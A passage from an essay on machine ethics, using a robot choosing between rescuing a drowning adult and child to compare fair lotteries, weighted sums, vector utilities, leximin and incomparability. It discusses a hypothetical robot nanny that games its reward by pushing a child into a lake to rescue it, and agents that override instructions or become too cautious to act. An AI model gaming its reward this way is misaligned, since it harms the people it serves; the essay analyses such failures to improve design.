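The philosopher John Broome gave the most influential account of why a chance matters to someone who ends up with nothing. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) base much of *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* on it. For Broome, a person has a claim to a good if fairness requires that they get it. If two patients have equally strong claims to one kidney, a hospital that just picks one patient overrides the other's claim. For a utilitarian, finding the best use for the kidney settles who should get it, but Broome thinks the patient who goes without still has a claim.

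Broome holds that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When a good is indivisible, a chance of getting it is a partial substitute. He adds that if people with equal claims should get equal chances, it would hardly be fair to give no chance to someone whose claim is only slightly weaker. He therefore suggests a weighted lottery, in which people with stronger claims have better chances.

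This doesn't make the lottery the right choice overall. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's remark that fairness is perfectly achieved if all the candidates get the same amount, even if they get nothing. On that view, a robot that let both people drown would be perfectly fair, so fairness can't be the only thing that matters. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) thinks tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that the rescuer should save the five anyway because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. He could accept that the robot treats the girl unfairly and still want it to go to Spooner.

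In *Against Fair Chances*, Eyal argues that fairness doesn't apply directly to risks and prospects, and that making them equal has no value in itself. If the girl loses a lottery, she drowns just as she would if the robot went straight to Spooner, and on this view the lottery gave her nothing of value.

### Separate people and unequal odds

Rawls objected in 1971 that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. One person can sensibly accept pain today for a greater benefit tomorrow, because the same person gets both. When a utilitarian adds up gains and losses across people, one person bears the loss and another gets the gain. Cohen, in *Don’t Count on Taurek*, traces scepticism about whether numbers matter partly to the related thought that different people's goods and harms don't add up to anything morally significant.

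Taurek took this further in 1977. If a rescuer can save either five people or one, saving the five is better for them and worse for the one, but Taurek denied that it is better overall. "Why not give each person an equal chance to survive?" he asked. He would toss a coin, even if the choice were between fifty people and one. Some of his followers think a coin toss is obligatory, while others think the rescuer may save either side.

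Taurek's cases compare one life with several. The river case has one life on each side, so nobody has to add several people's losses together. If the robot goes to the girl, Spooner loses a 45% chance of survival, and if it goes to him, she loses an 11% chance. A rescuer who refused to add across people could still compare these two losses and go to the person who would lose more. The separateness of persons is therefore a weaker objection here than in Taurek's cases. Someone who agrees with Taurek could reply that whoever dies loses a whole life, and that the girl's low odds don't make her death a smaller loss.

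Katharina Rasmussen's *Should the Probabilities Count?* (2012) extends the debate to cases like this one, where the chances of success differ. It argues that a coin toss and a lottery both make probabilities count in a problematic way, and that attempts to avoid this also run into difficulties.

Norman Daniels calls the general conflict the problem of fair chances and best outcomes. Two patients need the same heart, and each will die within a week without it. With the transplant, one would live for two years and the other for twenty. Giving the heart to the second patient produces more years of life, but the first can object to giving up her only chance. The river case raises the same conflict, except that the two people differ in their odds of survival instead of the years they would gain.

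Segal (2004), in *Fair Bias*, assumes that a better chance of survival gives someone a stronger claim to treatment. If a single dose of medicine has a 1/2 chance of saving one patient and a 1/4 chance of saving another, he gives the first patient twice the claim. Fumagalli (2021) defends a similar view in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*. He argues that two people whose lives are equally valuable can have unequal claims to a particular treatment, because one may need it more or be more likely to benefit.

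On the other side, the girl needs rescue as much as Spooner does, since both will drown without it. Her odds affect how much good the robot is likely to do, but that is already a reason for going to Spooner, and it isn't obvious that we should count it again when judging what is fair. Her odds must still matter to her claim somehow, because if they were zero, a rescue could do nothing for her and she would have no claim to one. Her claim must therefore shrink to nothing as her odds do, but it could stay close to full strength until they were very low.

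### Four rules for the river

These views support different rules. A robot could always go to the adult, hold a lottery weighted by each person's chance of survival, toss a coin, or choose the lottery that gives both people the same final chance of survival.

| Rule | Chance the robot goes to the adult | Adult survives | Child survives | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the adult | 100% | 45% | 0% | 0.45 |
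| Weighted lottery | 80% | 36% | 2.2% | 0.38 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 22.5% | 5.5% | 0.28 |
| Equal final chances | 20% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.18 |

Over 1,000 accidents like this one, always going to the adult would save 450 men and no girls. The weighted lottery would save about 362 men and 22 girls, or 67 fewer people in total. It gives the girl some chance, but her poor odds count against her twice, because they make the robot less likely to choose her and the rescue less likely to work. Spooner ends up almost 17 times as likely to survive as she is. The same happens with Segal's patients, whose final chances are 1/3 and 1/12 even though one claim is only twice as strong as the other.

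The coin toss saves 170 fewer lives per 1,000 accidents than always going to the adult. It gives both people the same chance that the robot will try to rescue them, which fits the view that their claims are equal, but Spooner remains about four times as likely to survive. It also ignores the odds, so the robot would go to the girl half the time even if her chance of survival were one in a million.

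Giving both people an equal chance of survival saves the fewest lives, about 273 fewer per 1,000 accidents than always going to the person with better odds. This rule is also perverse because the worse the girl's odds are, the more often the robot goes to her. If her chance fell to 1%, the robot would go to her almost 98% of the time, and each person would survive less than 1% of the time.

All three lotteries give up 4.09 men for each girl saved, which is the same as the break-even weight. A designer who judges by outcomes alone should send the robot to the girl every time if that trade is worth making, and to Spooner every time if it isn't. Only someone who values the chances themselves has a reason to choose a lottery.

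Segal shows that a machine could hold such a view and still maximise a single number. If it maximises the sum of the two people's final chances, it always goes to the adult. Maximising the sum of their square roots gives the weighted lottery, and maximising their product gives the coin toss. Maximising the lower of the two chances, a rule called maximin, equalises them. Only the plain sum is an expected utility as defined earlier, because the others depend on how chances are spread between people and not just on the average value of the outcomes.

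Segal prefers square roots to the product. In his example, 100 people are stranded at the north end of an island and 50 at the south end, and a boat can make one trip. If the boat has 50 seats, both formulas send it north two-thirds of the time. With more seats, a trip south would leave some empty. As the number of seats rises to 100, the square-root formula raises the chance of going north to 80%, while the product leaves it at two-thirds.

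Stefánsson, in *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, offers a moral reason for using a curve of this general kind. He argues that each extra bit of survival chance matters less the more chance a person already has. The square-root formula makes this effect so strong that raising the girl's chance from zero to 2.2% counts as much as raising Spooner's from 36% to 56%. Anyone who finds that excessive could choose a straighter curve, which would send the robot to Spooner more often.

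None of these lotteries would give Spooner what he wanted. He said 11% was enough, but the girl gets her full 11% chance of survival only if the robot is certain to go to her.

### Whether machines should draw lots

Jain and colleagues argue that many machine-learning-based allocations of scarce goods should include some randomness. One of their reasons is Broome's, that people with weaker claims should still get a chance. They also argue that predictions about individuals are too uncertain to justify always choosing the top-ranked person. A model may rank someone low because its training data contained few similar people, and if decision-makers always follow the ranking, that person will lose every time.

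The problem grows when many organisations use the same software. Jain and colleagues cite a figure that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use one supplier's hiring tools, so an applicant whom the software underrates could be shut out of much of the job market. In their simulations, a lottery among candidates near the cut-off reduced expected success by about 2 percentage points. With more than two decision-makers, it cut the share of candidates rejected by all of them by over 20%.

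Jain and colleagues also tested lotteries on Swiss unemployment records, where the task was to help the quarter of people most likely to stay out of work for at least a year. They trained 11 versions of a model on random halves of the data. People whom every version put in the top quarter got a place, and the others entered a lottery weighted by how many versions had put them there. With one type of model, this assigned 32% of the places by lottery, and the share of places going to people who did stay unemployed fell from 64.3% to 64.1%. They conclude that the apparent loss of accuracy from a lottery may sometimes be an illusion, because the predictions were never precise enough to separate the candidates.

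The gap between the estimates is much larger in the river case. In the earlier example, one of nine comparable children in the records survived. If the robot repeatedly sampled nine records at random from those nine, allowing repeats, the girl's estimated chance would exceed Spooner's 45% in about one sample in 700. The argument supports randomising between patients with chances of 51% and 49%, but here a lottery based on that uncertainty would almost always send the robot to Spooner.

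The argument about repeated rejection is also weaker for a single rescue, because the girl drowns after one refusal, while a job applicant whom one company turns down by lottery can apply to another. It works better for groups. If children usually have lower odds of survival than adults, a fleet of identical robots that always saves the person with the better odds will keep leaving children behind, and a lottery would at least save some of them.

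Jain and colleagues rule out lotteries for criminal trials, where a court must judge each defendant separately, and they accept that very unequal claims call for a different approach. They take this second point from the philosopher Brad Hooker, who thinks it would be very unfair if someone with a trivial claim won a weighted lottery against someone whose life was at stake. Jain and colleagues apply it to two patients with survival chances of 99% and 1%, and propose giving some of the resources directly to the strongest claimants and holding a lottery only among those near the cut-off. They don't specify how large a gap is too large for a lottery, so the proposal doesn't settle a choice between people with survival chances of 45% and 11%.

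Fumagalli had earlier argued that hospitals should usually give scarce treatments directly to the patients with the strongest claims. He points out that a hospital can do this by knowing only whose claim is strongest, but must also know how much stronger it is to run a weighted lottery. Similarly, the robot can go to Spooner if it is confident that his chance of survival is higher, but it needs the ratio between the two chances to set up an 80–20 lottery. Fumagalli also argues that a lottery doesn't relieve anyone of responsibility, because somebody still decided to leave a life to chance.

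A similar worry is that nobody can calculate the strength of claims. Jain and colleagues reply that every method of allocation faces uncertainty about what to measure. That defends using claims rather than utilities, which are also hard to measure, but it doesn't answer Fumagalli's point that an order is easier to establish than a ratio.

They also suggest a compromise: a designer who wants to keep maximising utility can treat the satisfaction of claims as one more objective, so that giving someone a fair chance adds to the total. Based on the table, the robot would choose the weighted lottery over always saving Spooner only if the lottery's fairness were worth at least 0.067 of a life. For the coin toss, the figure is 0.17. The designer would then need a way to trade fairness against survival.

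## Combining several objectives, or keeping them apart

A rescue robot might have to balance survival against fairness, and also follow orders, avoid danger and act quickly. The usual way to combine these objectives is scalarisation, which turns an option's scores on several objectives into one number. In the simplest version, the designer multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results.

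Such a sum could include Spooner's order to save Sarah. If obeying an order is worth b lives, going to Sarah scores 0.11 + b and going to Spooner scores 0.45, so the robot obeys if b is above 0.34. But a robot with b set to 0.35 would also obey an order to let a lone swimmer drown if its chance of saving the swimmer were only 30%.

### A rescue score in use

MiniSAR, a simulated search-and-rescue task, has a more detailed score of this kind. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, used it to test when a machine should depart from its instructions for moral reasons. A user tells a rescue vehicle to save one particular victim, and the vehicle may come across others on the way. It can rate any situation with this formula:

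U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

"Rescued" is the number of victims the vehicle has delivered to a safe haven, and "carrying" is the number on board. Hazard exposure is the penalty for entering dangerous areas, such as fire or floodwater. Delivering a victim who would otherwise die adds 200 points, so a life is worth 200 units of time in the formula. This does no harm in MiniSAR, where every victim's deadline runs out after 45 units. In a search lasting hours, the same weights could lead the vehicle to abandon someone to finish sooner.

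In the river, ignoring hazards and time, the formula gives:

Go to the adult: 0.45 × 100 − 0.55 × 100 − 100 = −110

Go to the child: 0.11 × 100 − 0.89 × 100 − 100 = −178

The robot goes to Spooner unless reaching him takes more than 68 units of time longer than reaching the girl. A delay also lowers a drowning person's chance of survival, so if the survival estimates already include that effect, the formula counts the delay twice.

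Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compared five agents on 1,000 random maps, each with five victims and five hazard zones. The vehicle could carry two people at a time. The last column below gives the results when entering a hazard zone broke a rule but took no extra time.

| Agent | Stops for other victims | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Saves the assigned victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
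| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent saved an average of 1.54 victims per map, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. In a second set of runs, each move into a hazard zone took five extra units of time. This slowed the amoral agent's shortcuts through hazards, so it saved its assigned victim only 72.6% of the time. The utilitarian agent saved its assigned victim least often, and the dutiful agent saved the most victims overall.

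Muñoz-Avila and colleagues see these results as evidence of the limits of purely utilitarian reasoning. But their utilitarian agent is short-sighted. It decides whether to make a detour by comparing its current score with its projected score at the moment it picks up the extra victim. A pick-up adds 50 points, and crossing five cells of clear ground subtracts about five, so the agent will stop for almost any nearby victim. If the detour later makes it miss the assigned victim's deadline, the comparison leaves out that death because it happens after the pick-up.

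An agent that projected the same score to the end of the mission would take the death into account. With the time penalty, the dutiful agent saved more people than the utilitarian agent, took less time and stayed out of the hazard zones, so it scored better on the utilitarian agent's own formula. The utilitarian agent did worse in these runs because it didn't look far enough ahead, and a designer could fix that while keeping a single score.

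The dutiful agent also has a rule, separate from the sum, that it must refuse any detour that would make the assigned rescue impossible, however well the detour scores. If Spooner's order counted as an assignment, a robot like this would go to the girl. But the rule checks only whether the robot can reach the victim in time, yes or no, so a designer would have to decide whether an 11% chance of survival passes.

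### The robot that pushes a child into a lake

A utility function can also go wrong because of what it counts. Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022), in *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, imagine a robot nanny that gets a utility of 0.5 when a child has been rescued from the water and −0.2 when a child is in the water. The robot scores 0 if it does nothing, but −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 if it pushes a child into a lake and then pulls the child out, and it can keep doing this.

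MiniSAR's formula has the same weakness, since it adds 100 points for a rescued victim and none for a person who was never in danger. However, the vehicle in the simulation has no way of putting anyone in danger.

One fix is to reward the robot for the child's safety instead of for the rescue. The child is already safe on the shore, so pushing the child in and rescuing it earns no reward and still lowers the score by 0.2. Yun and colleagues instead score the whole sequence of events, so that the robot's responsibility for the danger can affect the result. They list properties that such a score might have. Under "redundancy", repeating the same sequence has less effect each time. Under "non-recovery", nothing the robot does later can make up for a bad act.

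Non-recovery has its own drawback, because a robot that accidentally knocked a child into the lake couldn't raise its score by pulling the child out. It would rescue the child only if leaving the child there lowered the score even further. Yun and colleagues doubt that standard utility-based approaches can capture responsibility, but they also score a sequence with a single number, between −1 and 1. They disagree with the standard approach about what that number should depend on.

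Responsibility makes no difference in the river case, because the robot did not endanger either person.

### Compromises that a weighted sum cannot choose

A more general objection is that weighted sums can't select certain options, whatever the weights. Peter Vamplew and colleagues raised this as part of their argument in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018). They proposed giving a machine a vector utility, which is a list with one score for each objective, and a more flexible rule for choosing between lists.

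The geometry is easiest to see in an example. Suppose a care robot can watch over a frail patient in five ways, which score differently for the patient's safety and privacy. (The figures are an illustration.)

| Action | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Watch constantly | 10 | 0 |
| Watch most of the time | 7 | 2 |
| Check in regularly | 4 | 4 |
| Check in occasionally | 2 | 7 |
| Stay away | 0 | 10 |

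No action here beats another on both objectives, so someone could reasonably choose any of them. Suppose safety has weight w and privacy has weight 1 − w. Constant watching then scores 10w and staying away scores 10 − 10w, so at least one of them always scores 5 or more. Regular check-ins score 4 at every weight, so they never have the highest score.

Watching most of the time scores 7w + 2(1 − w), or 2 + 5w. It beats constant watching only if w is below 0.4, and it beats staying away only if w is above about 0.53. No weight meets both conditions. The same argument, with the objectives swapped, rules out occasional check-ins. On a graph of safety against privacy, all three compromises lie below the straight line between the two extremes, and for any weights, one end of that line has a higher weighted sum than any point below it. Changing the weights can therefore only switch the robot from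 constant watching to staying away.

Other rules can select the compromises. A rule that maximises the lower of the two scores selects regular check-ins. A thresholded lexicographic rule first secures a set level of one objective, then maximises the other. If safety must reach 7, the best remaining action for privacy is watching most of the time. A threshold of 4 gives regular check-ins, and 2 gives occasional ones.

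A defender of weighted sums can reply that tossing a coin between the two extremes scores an average of 5 on each objective, which is higher than regular check-ins score on either. This reply assumes that only averages matter, which Diamond's coin-toss example also calls into question. A patient who wants some safety and some privacy may not want to gamble on getting only one.

### Two people as two objectives

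The geometric objection doesn't apply to the river case, because the robot has only two options and no compromise between them. If each person's chance of survival is a separate objective, with the adult's listed first, going to the adult scores (0.45, 0) and going to the child scores (0, 0.11). A weighted sum can select either option, and the choice switches at the break-even weight, where the child's survival counts 4.09 times as much as the adult's.

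A robot that keeps the scores apart still has to compare the two lives, because it needs a rule for choosing between the lists of scores. Most such rules also pick the adult. Suppose a rule treats the two people alike, so that swapping them makes no difference, and always prefers to raise one person's chance of survival if this doesn't lower the other's. Going to the child gives the child an 11% chance and the adult none. By the first condition, that is just as good as giving the adult 11% and the child none. Going to the adult gives him 45% and the child none, which is better by the second condition. So any rule that meets both conditions sends the robot to the adult.

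A designer who wants a robot to save the girl therefore has to drop one of the conditions or change the set-up. The robot could treat people differently by age, score something other than their chance of survival, or have the option of a lottery.

### Children first

A lexicographic order can treat people differently by age without using weights. It compares options on the most important objective and considers the next one only if the first is tied. Under the rule "children first", the child's chance of survival is 11% if the robot goes to her and zero if it doesn't, so it goes to her without considering Spooner's 45% chance.

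The rule would give the same result if Sarah's chance were 1%. Over 1,000 such accidents, it would save about 10 girls, whereas going to the adults would save about 450 men. It would also send the robot to a child with a 1% chance even if the adult's rescue were certain. Someone who thinks Sarah's 11% was enough may not think 1% is, so Spooner's complaint doesn't commit him to this rule.

Using estimated probabilities makes the result even more extreme. Logistic regression, a common way to estimate survival, never produces a probability of exactly zero. A robot that relied on it would go to a child whom any doctor could see was dead, because even an estimate of one in a billion is above zero.

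If a rule ranks people by their chance of survival and uses age only to break ties, as the kidney exchange did with the public's scores, age will hardly ever matter, because two survival estimates are hardly ever exactly equal. A designer might treat any two chances within five percentage points of each other as tied, but this can make the ranking circular. Suppose a child has a 40% chance, a teenager 44% and an adult 48%. The child comes before the teenager and the teenager before the adult, because each pair counts as tied and the younger person wins. But the adult comes before the child, because their chances differ by eight points.

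A threshold avoids that problem. Under a standard thresholded lexicographic rule, the robot would raise the child's chance of survival as far as it can up to, say, 10%, and then do its best for the adult. If a rescue would give Sarah an 11% chance, the robot would go to her. If she already had a 10% chance of getting out alone, it would go to Spooner. If a rescue could give her only a 9% chance, the robot would still go to her, because 9% is closer to the threshold than the zero chance she would have without it. Spooner's words suggest a different threshold rule, under which the robot gives up on the child if her chance is too low. A designer would have to state which rule the robot should follow.

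Thresholds can also make a machine too cautious. In simulations by Vamplew and colleagues, an agent with a safety threshold sometimes stopped doing anything useful when the risk of crossing it was too high. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, favour a smooth curve instead, with exponentially larger penalties for larger losses and diminishing returns for larger gains. On a standard toy problem, their agent learned faster than one with a threshold. A robot using such a curve would still choose to save Spooner if it treated both people alike, because the curve satisfies both conditions of the earlier argument.

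### Protecting the worst-off person

Someone who dislikes trading one person's survival against another's might want the robot to protect whoever would be worst off. The philosopher Derek Leben proposed such a rule for self-driving cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). His algorithm applies maximin to each person's chance of surviving a crash. Maximin is the rule that Rawls expected people to choose behind the veil of ignorance.

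Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) sets out the procedure with an example. Four pedestrians step in front of a car with one passenger. If the car brakes, it hits them, and each has a 5% chance of survival while the passenger has 99%. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1% chance and each pedestrian has 99%. The algorithm then takes these steps:

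1. Find the lowest chance of survival under each action. Here it is 5% for braking and 1% for swerving.
2. Choose the action whose lowest chance is higher, in this case braking.
3. If the actions tie, set aside the tied figure and compare the next-lowest ones. If nothing separates the actions in the end, choose at random.

Adding the third step to maximin gives a rule that philosophers and economists call leximin. In the river case, the person the robot leaves behind has no chance of survival, so the lowest figure is zero either way. Leximin then compares the next-lowest figures, 45% for saving the adult and 11% for saving the girl, and the robot goes to the adult. Putting the worst-off person first does not help the girl here, because either person would be equally badly off if left behind.

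That result is fragile. If Spooner had a 1% chance of getting out without help and the girl had none, going to her would leave the lower of their two chances of survival at 1%, while going to him would leave it at zero, so the robot would go to the girl. Adding up expected survivors would still favour Spooner, 0.45 to 0.12.

The choice also depends on what the algorithm measures. Leben allows that a version of it could use quality-adjusted life-years. Suppose both people would be in full health and the robot compares the expected years they have left. Whoever is left behind has none, so the robot next compares the expected years of the person it tries to save, which are 20.3 for Spooner and 7.5 for the girl, and it goes to Spooner. If it also counts the years already lived, it goes to the girl however poor her odds, for the same reason as under the earlier rule that protected the shorter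 life.

Leben's critics object that the algorithm gives little weight to anyone but the worst-off person. In the car example, braking gives 1.19 expected survivors and swerving gives 3.97. Leben replies that people who had no idea which of the five they would be might prefer maximin, and that any moral rule leads to some counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently. But if someone behind the veil is equally likely to be any of the five, they have about a 24% chance of surviving if the car brakes and a 79% chance if it swerves, so they would need a very strong aversion to the worst outcome to choose braking.

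Rawls applies maximin to the distribution of "primary goods", the things people want whatever their plans in life. Survival is plausibly one of them, but the algorithm compares chances of survival. A 5% chance of survival is a gamble on a primary good, and it isn't obvious that maximin should apply to gambles.

The rule also violates the continuity axiom. Suppose ten people are in danger and there are three options:

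- X gives one person a 50% chance and the other nine 99%.
- Y gives everyone 50%.
- Z gives one person 40% and the other nine 99%.

Leximin ranks X above Y and Y above Z. If X is mixed with a 1% probability of Z, the one person's chance of being saved falls from 50% to 49.9%. Leximin then ranks the mixture below Y, even though the mixture would save about 9.4 people on average and Y would save five. Any smaller probability of Z has the same effect. A Rawlsian can accept the violation, since the axiom is not a moral principle, but would still have to defend giving up about four lives on average to spare one person a tenth of a percentage point of risk.

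A more practical worry is that the algorithm rewards people for being more vulnerable. The car protects its passenger because a crash would be slightly more dangerous for the passenger than for the pedestrians, and it would swerve if the pedestrians were in more danger. Philosophical Disquisitions notes that this might give people a reason not to protect themselves on the road, but says the effect is probably overstated, since such dilemmas are rare and safety precautions help in every other kind of accident.

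How the algorithm handles ties matters when one side has more people. Suppose a rescuer can save either one person or five, and whoever is left behind dies. Ordinary leximin compares the survival chances one at a time, starting with the lowest. The lowest is zero under both options, but the second lowest is zero only if the rescuer saves the one, so the rescuer saves the five. If Leben's third step instead sets aside all the zeros together, everyone remaining on each side is certain to survive, and the rescuer chooses at random. The two versions agree in the river case.

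### Two composite scores

Institutions that have to combine several aims often use a points system. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the US transplant system, introduced one for donor lungs in March 2023. A patient could get up to 25 points for medical urgency and up to 25 for expected survival after a transplant. Another 15 were for patients hard to match because of their blood type, immune sensitivity or height, 10 were for efficient delivery of the organ, and 5 were for people who had donated an organ. The remaining 20 went to patients who had joined the waiting list before turning 18.

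Those 20 points, unlike a weight on a child's life, can send a robot to a child it can't save. Suppose a rescue robot gave each person 25 points times their chance of survival, plus 20 for a child. Spooner would get 11.25 points and Sarah 22.75, so the robot would go to her. But it would also go to her if she had no chance of survival, because she would still have 20 points. A weight multiplies the chance of survival, so a child who can't be saved scores zero however high the weight is.

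The flat bonus does less harm in transplantation because doctors don't usually list a patient who has almost no chance of benefiting. Nobody has screened the people drowning in a river, so a designer who borrowed the bonus would need to multiply it by the child's chance of survival or set a minimum chance below which the child gets no bonus.

The other composite score is for ordinary driving. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich developed planning software that distributes risk fairly among road users and incorporates 20 recommendations from a European Commission expert group, according to the university's press release *Autonomous driving*. Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues published the method in 2023. The planner estimates the risk that each possible path poses to each person from the probability of a collision and the likely harm. It then scores each path with a weighted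 sum whose terms include the total risk, the risk to the worst-off person and the inequality between people's risks.

This approach suits everyday traffic, where a car can move slightly away from a cyclist and slightly closer to a truck. The river has no intermediate positions, and the inequality term gives an odd result there. Suppose the robot adds up both people's risks of death and then adds e times the difference between them, and picks the lower score:

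Go to the adult: 0.55 + 1 + 0.45e = 1.55 + 0.45e

Go to the child: 1 + 0.89 + 0.11e = 1.89 + 0.11e

The robot goes to the girl if e is above 1, because going to her leaves both people with similarly terrible prospects. Such a robot would go to her even if her chance of survival were zero, since both people would then be certain to die and their risks would be equal. This score therefore violates the condition that improving one person's chance is good if it doesn't reduce the other's. Adding a term for the worst-off person makes no difference, because that person's risk of death is 100% either way.

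Geisslinger developed the work into a doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), with Leben as one of the examiners. The planner's sum includes both total risk and the risk to the worst-off person, so it combines two approaches that Leben had treated as alternatives. The designer must then decide how much each should count, which neither utilitarians nor Rawlsians can settle from their own theory.

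### Whether one number is enough

Many researchers in reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error to get more reward, see no need for vectors. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues argued that maximising a single reward could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues answered with *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). Their dispute is mainly about how to build capable and safe AI, but anyone who wants to keep two people's scores apart in the river case could make a reply like Vamplew's.

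A reader of Smith and colleagues' essay replies that if a machine calculates a vector V and then applies a function S to turn it into one number, it is still maximising a single objective, S(V), with a more complicated formula. This is true of most of the rules above. In the care example, a designer could multiply safety by privacy and maximise the product, which picks regular check-ins. The geometric argument counts against adding scores in fixed proportions, but not against using one number.

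A "children first" rule can often be expressed as a single utility function, even if it uses the adult's chance of survival only to break ties. No real-valued function can represent this lexicographic order when both chances vary continuously. But if the robot rounds the chances to whole percentages, it can multiply the child's percentage by 101 and add the adult's. One percentage point for the child then outweighs any possible gain for the adult. In a choice between one child and one adult, a robot that put the child first because it refused on principle to weigh their lives would therefore act exactly like one that gave the child's life 101 times the weight of the adult's.

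A number can rank options without being an expected utility. Leximin over people's chances violates the continuity axiom, so no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function can represent it. Someone who says that one number is enough may mean only that a machine needs some score for its options, which is easy to accept. Defenders of fair lotteries and of maximin reject the stronger claim that this score must be a probability-weighted average of the values of outcomes.

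The reader who made the comment still sees value in keeping the vector, because people can inspect it and can change how the machine combines the scores while it is running. Both would be useful in a rescue robot. With a weight of 4 on the child's life, the final scores are 0.45 for Spooner and 0.44 for the girl, and investigators who saw only those scores would not learn that her chance of survival was about a quarter of his. If the robot also recorded the two chances and the weight, they could check the estimates and the moral judgement separately. If a public body decided that the weight should be 5, engineers could change it without retraining the survival model.

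Smith and colleagues also hope that several objectives can limit each other. A robot with a separate objective of not endangering anyone might not push a child into a lake, whatever reward it got for rescues. But a single sum could also prevent the push if the penalty for pushing exceeded the 0.3 the robot would gain.

Smith and colleagues also list problems with their approach. More objectives can combine in many more ways, which may make a machine harder to predict. Somebody has to put the objectives on comparable scales so that one doesn't dominate the rest, which is the same task as choosing weights. A very cautious agent with many objectives might never act at all. They think this could be a good moment to ask a human. That is sensible for a robot planning a patient's week, but in the river case both people could drown while the robot waited for an answer.

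Unlike a single number, a vector of scores can leave two rescues unranked without making them tied. Going to Spooner is better for him and going to the girl is better for her, so if the designer adds no rule for combining their scores, the robot has only a partial order over the two rescues.

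## When the two rescues cannot be ranked

A robot may be unable to rank the two rescues because it lacks the information to tell which is better. But some philosophers think the rescues may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting lack of a preference a preferential gap. Its example is a person choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom.

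### The small-improvement argument

A rescuer might compare the girl's 11% chance with Spooner's 45% and find the choice evenly balanced. If the two rescues were exactly equal, raising the girl's chance to 12% would make going to her better, because it would improve an option that was already as good as going to him. At the break-even weight, her score would rise from 0.45 to about 0.49. Yet the rescuer may find the new choice just as hard. If that reaction is correct, the two rescues were never equal.

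The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts this argument but thinks such options can be "on a par" rather than incomparable. Parity is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She argues that if the girl had no chance at all, going to Spooner would clearly be better, so the two rescues would be comparable. It's hard to believe that adding a single percentage point to her chance could make comparable rescues incomparable, so they should still be comparable after her chance has risen point by point to 11%. Critics reply that the same reasoning would prove that a heap of sand stays a heap however many grains someone removes.

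A more basic objection is that the rescuer may just be ignorant of the right weight on the girl's life. If that weight is exactly 4, the robot should save Spooner when her chance is 11% (0.44 against his 0.45) and save her when it is 12% (0.48). A rescuer who knows only that the weight is somewhere near 4 would hesitate in both cases, although one rescue is better each time. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2015) describes incomplete preferences as this kind of ignorance. It compares a voter who knows nothing about two candidates with one who knows both and thinks them equally suited, and says only the first has incomplete preferences. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley 2019) adds a third possibility, a person torn between aims that cannot be traded off against each other. Hesitation at both 11% and 12% is good evidence against exact equality,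 but it fits ignorance as well as it fits being torn.

### Money pumps

The usual argument that a rational agent must rank every pair of options is that an agent with gaps in its ranking can be exploited. Suppose the robot is swimming towards the girl, whose chance of survival is 12%. It has no ranking between the two rescues, so it may turn towards Spooner. After a few strokes it still has no ranking, so it may turn back. But the detour took time, and her chance is now 11%. Each turn was permissible, yet the robot has ended up with a worse version of the rescue it began. In the financial version, a trader takes a little money from the agent in each round of trades and repeats them until the agent is broke, which is why philosophers call this a money pump.

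Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit the most extensive version of the argument to Johan Gustafsson, who uses it to defend completeness and then derives the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms with its help. They also report Elliott Thornley's reply that an agent with gaps in its preferences can escape the pump by never accepting an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. A robot that left the girl at 12% would then refuse to return to her at 11%, and would carry on to Spooner. Petersen (2023) turned this into a formal choice rule that protects such agents from money pumps.

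The rule makes the robot's choice depend on its past. Two robots in the same place, facing the same odds, could act differently because one had earlier turned away from the girl. Gustafsson's argument relies on a principle that forbids this, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the replies seriously challenge that principle. Some dependence on the past seems sensible in a rescue, since a rescuer who sticks with one person will usually do better than one who keeps turning round. But the rule needs an exception for new information. If Spooner drowned before the robot reached him, the rule, read literally, would stop the robot from going back to the girl, because her chance of survival would be lower than the one it had turned down.

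Hibbard's case for complete rankings is more practical. He argues that incomplete preferences don't let an agent choose a most preferred outcome, so it may have no way to decide between two actions. If two actions have equal value, he would let the machine flip a coin. The robot at the river does have to choose, because if it waits for a ranking, it has in effect chosen to save nobody. It therefore needs some way to act without a ranking, but that doesn't show that one rescue is better than the other.

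### A range of acceptable weights

A designer who doubts that any single weight is correct can give the robot a range of them. One option ranks above another if it scores higher at every weight in the range. If it scores higher at some weights and lower at others, the robot leaves the pair unranked.

| Acceptable weights on the child's life | Score for going to the child | Score for going to the adult | Result |
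|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.11 to 0.33 | 0.45 | Adult |
| 1 to 6 | 0.11 to 0.66 | 0.45 | Unranked |
| 5 to 10 | 0.55 to 1.10 | 0.45 | Child |

Saving nobody scores zero at every weight, so it ranks below both rescues in every row.

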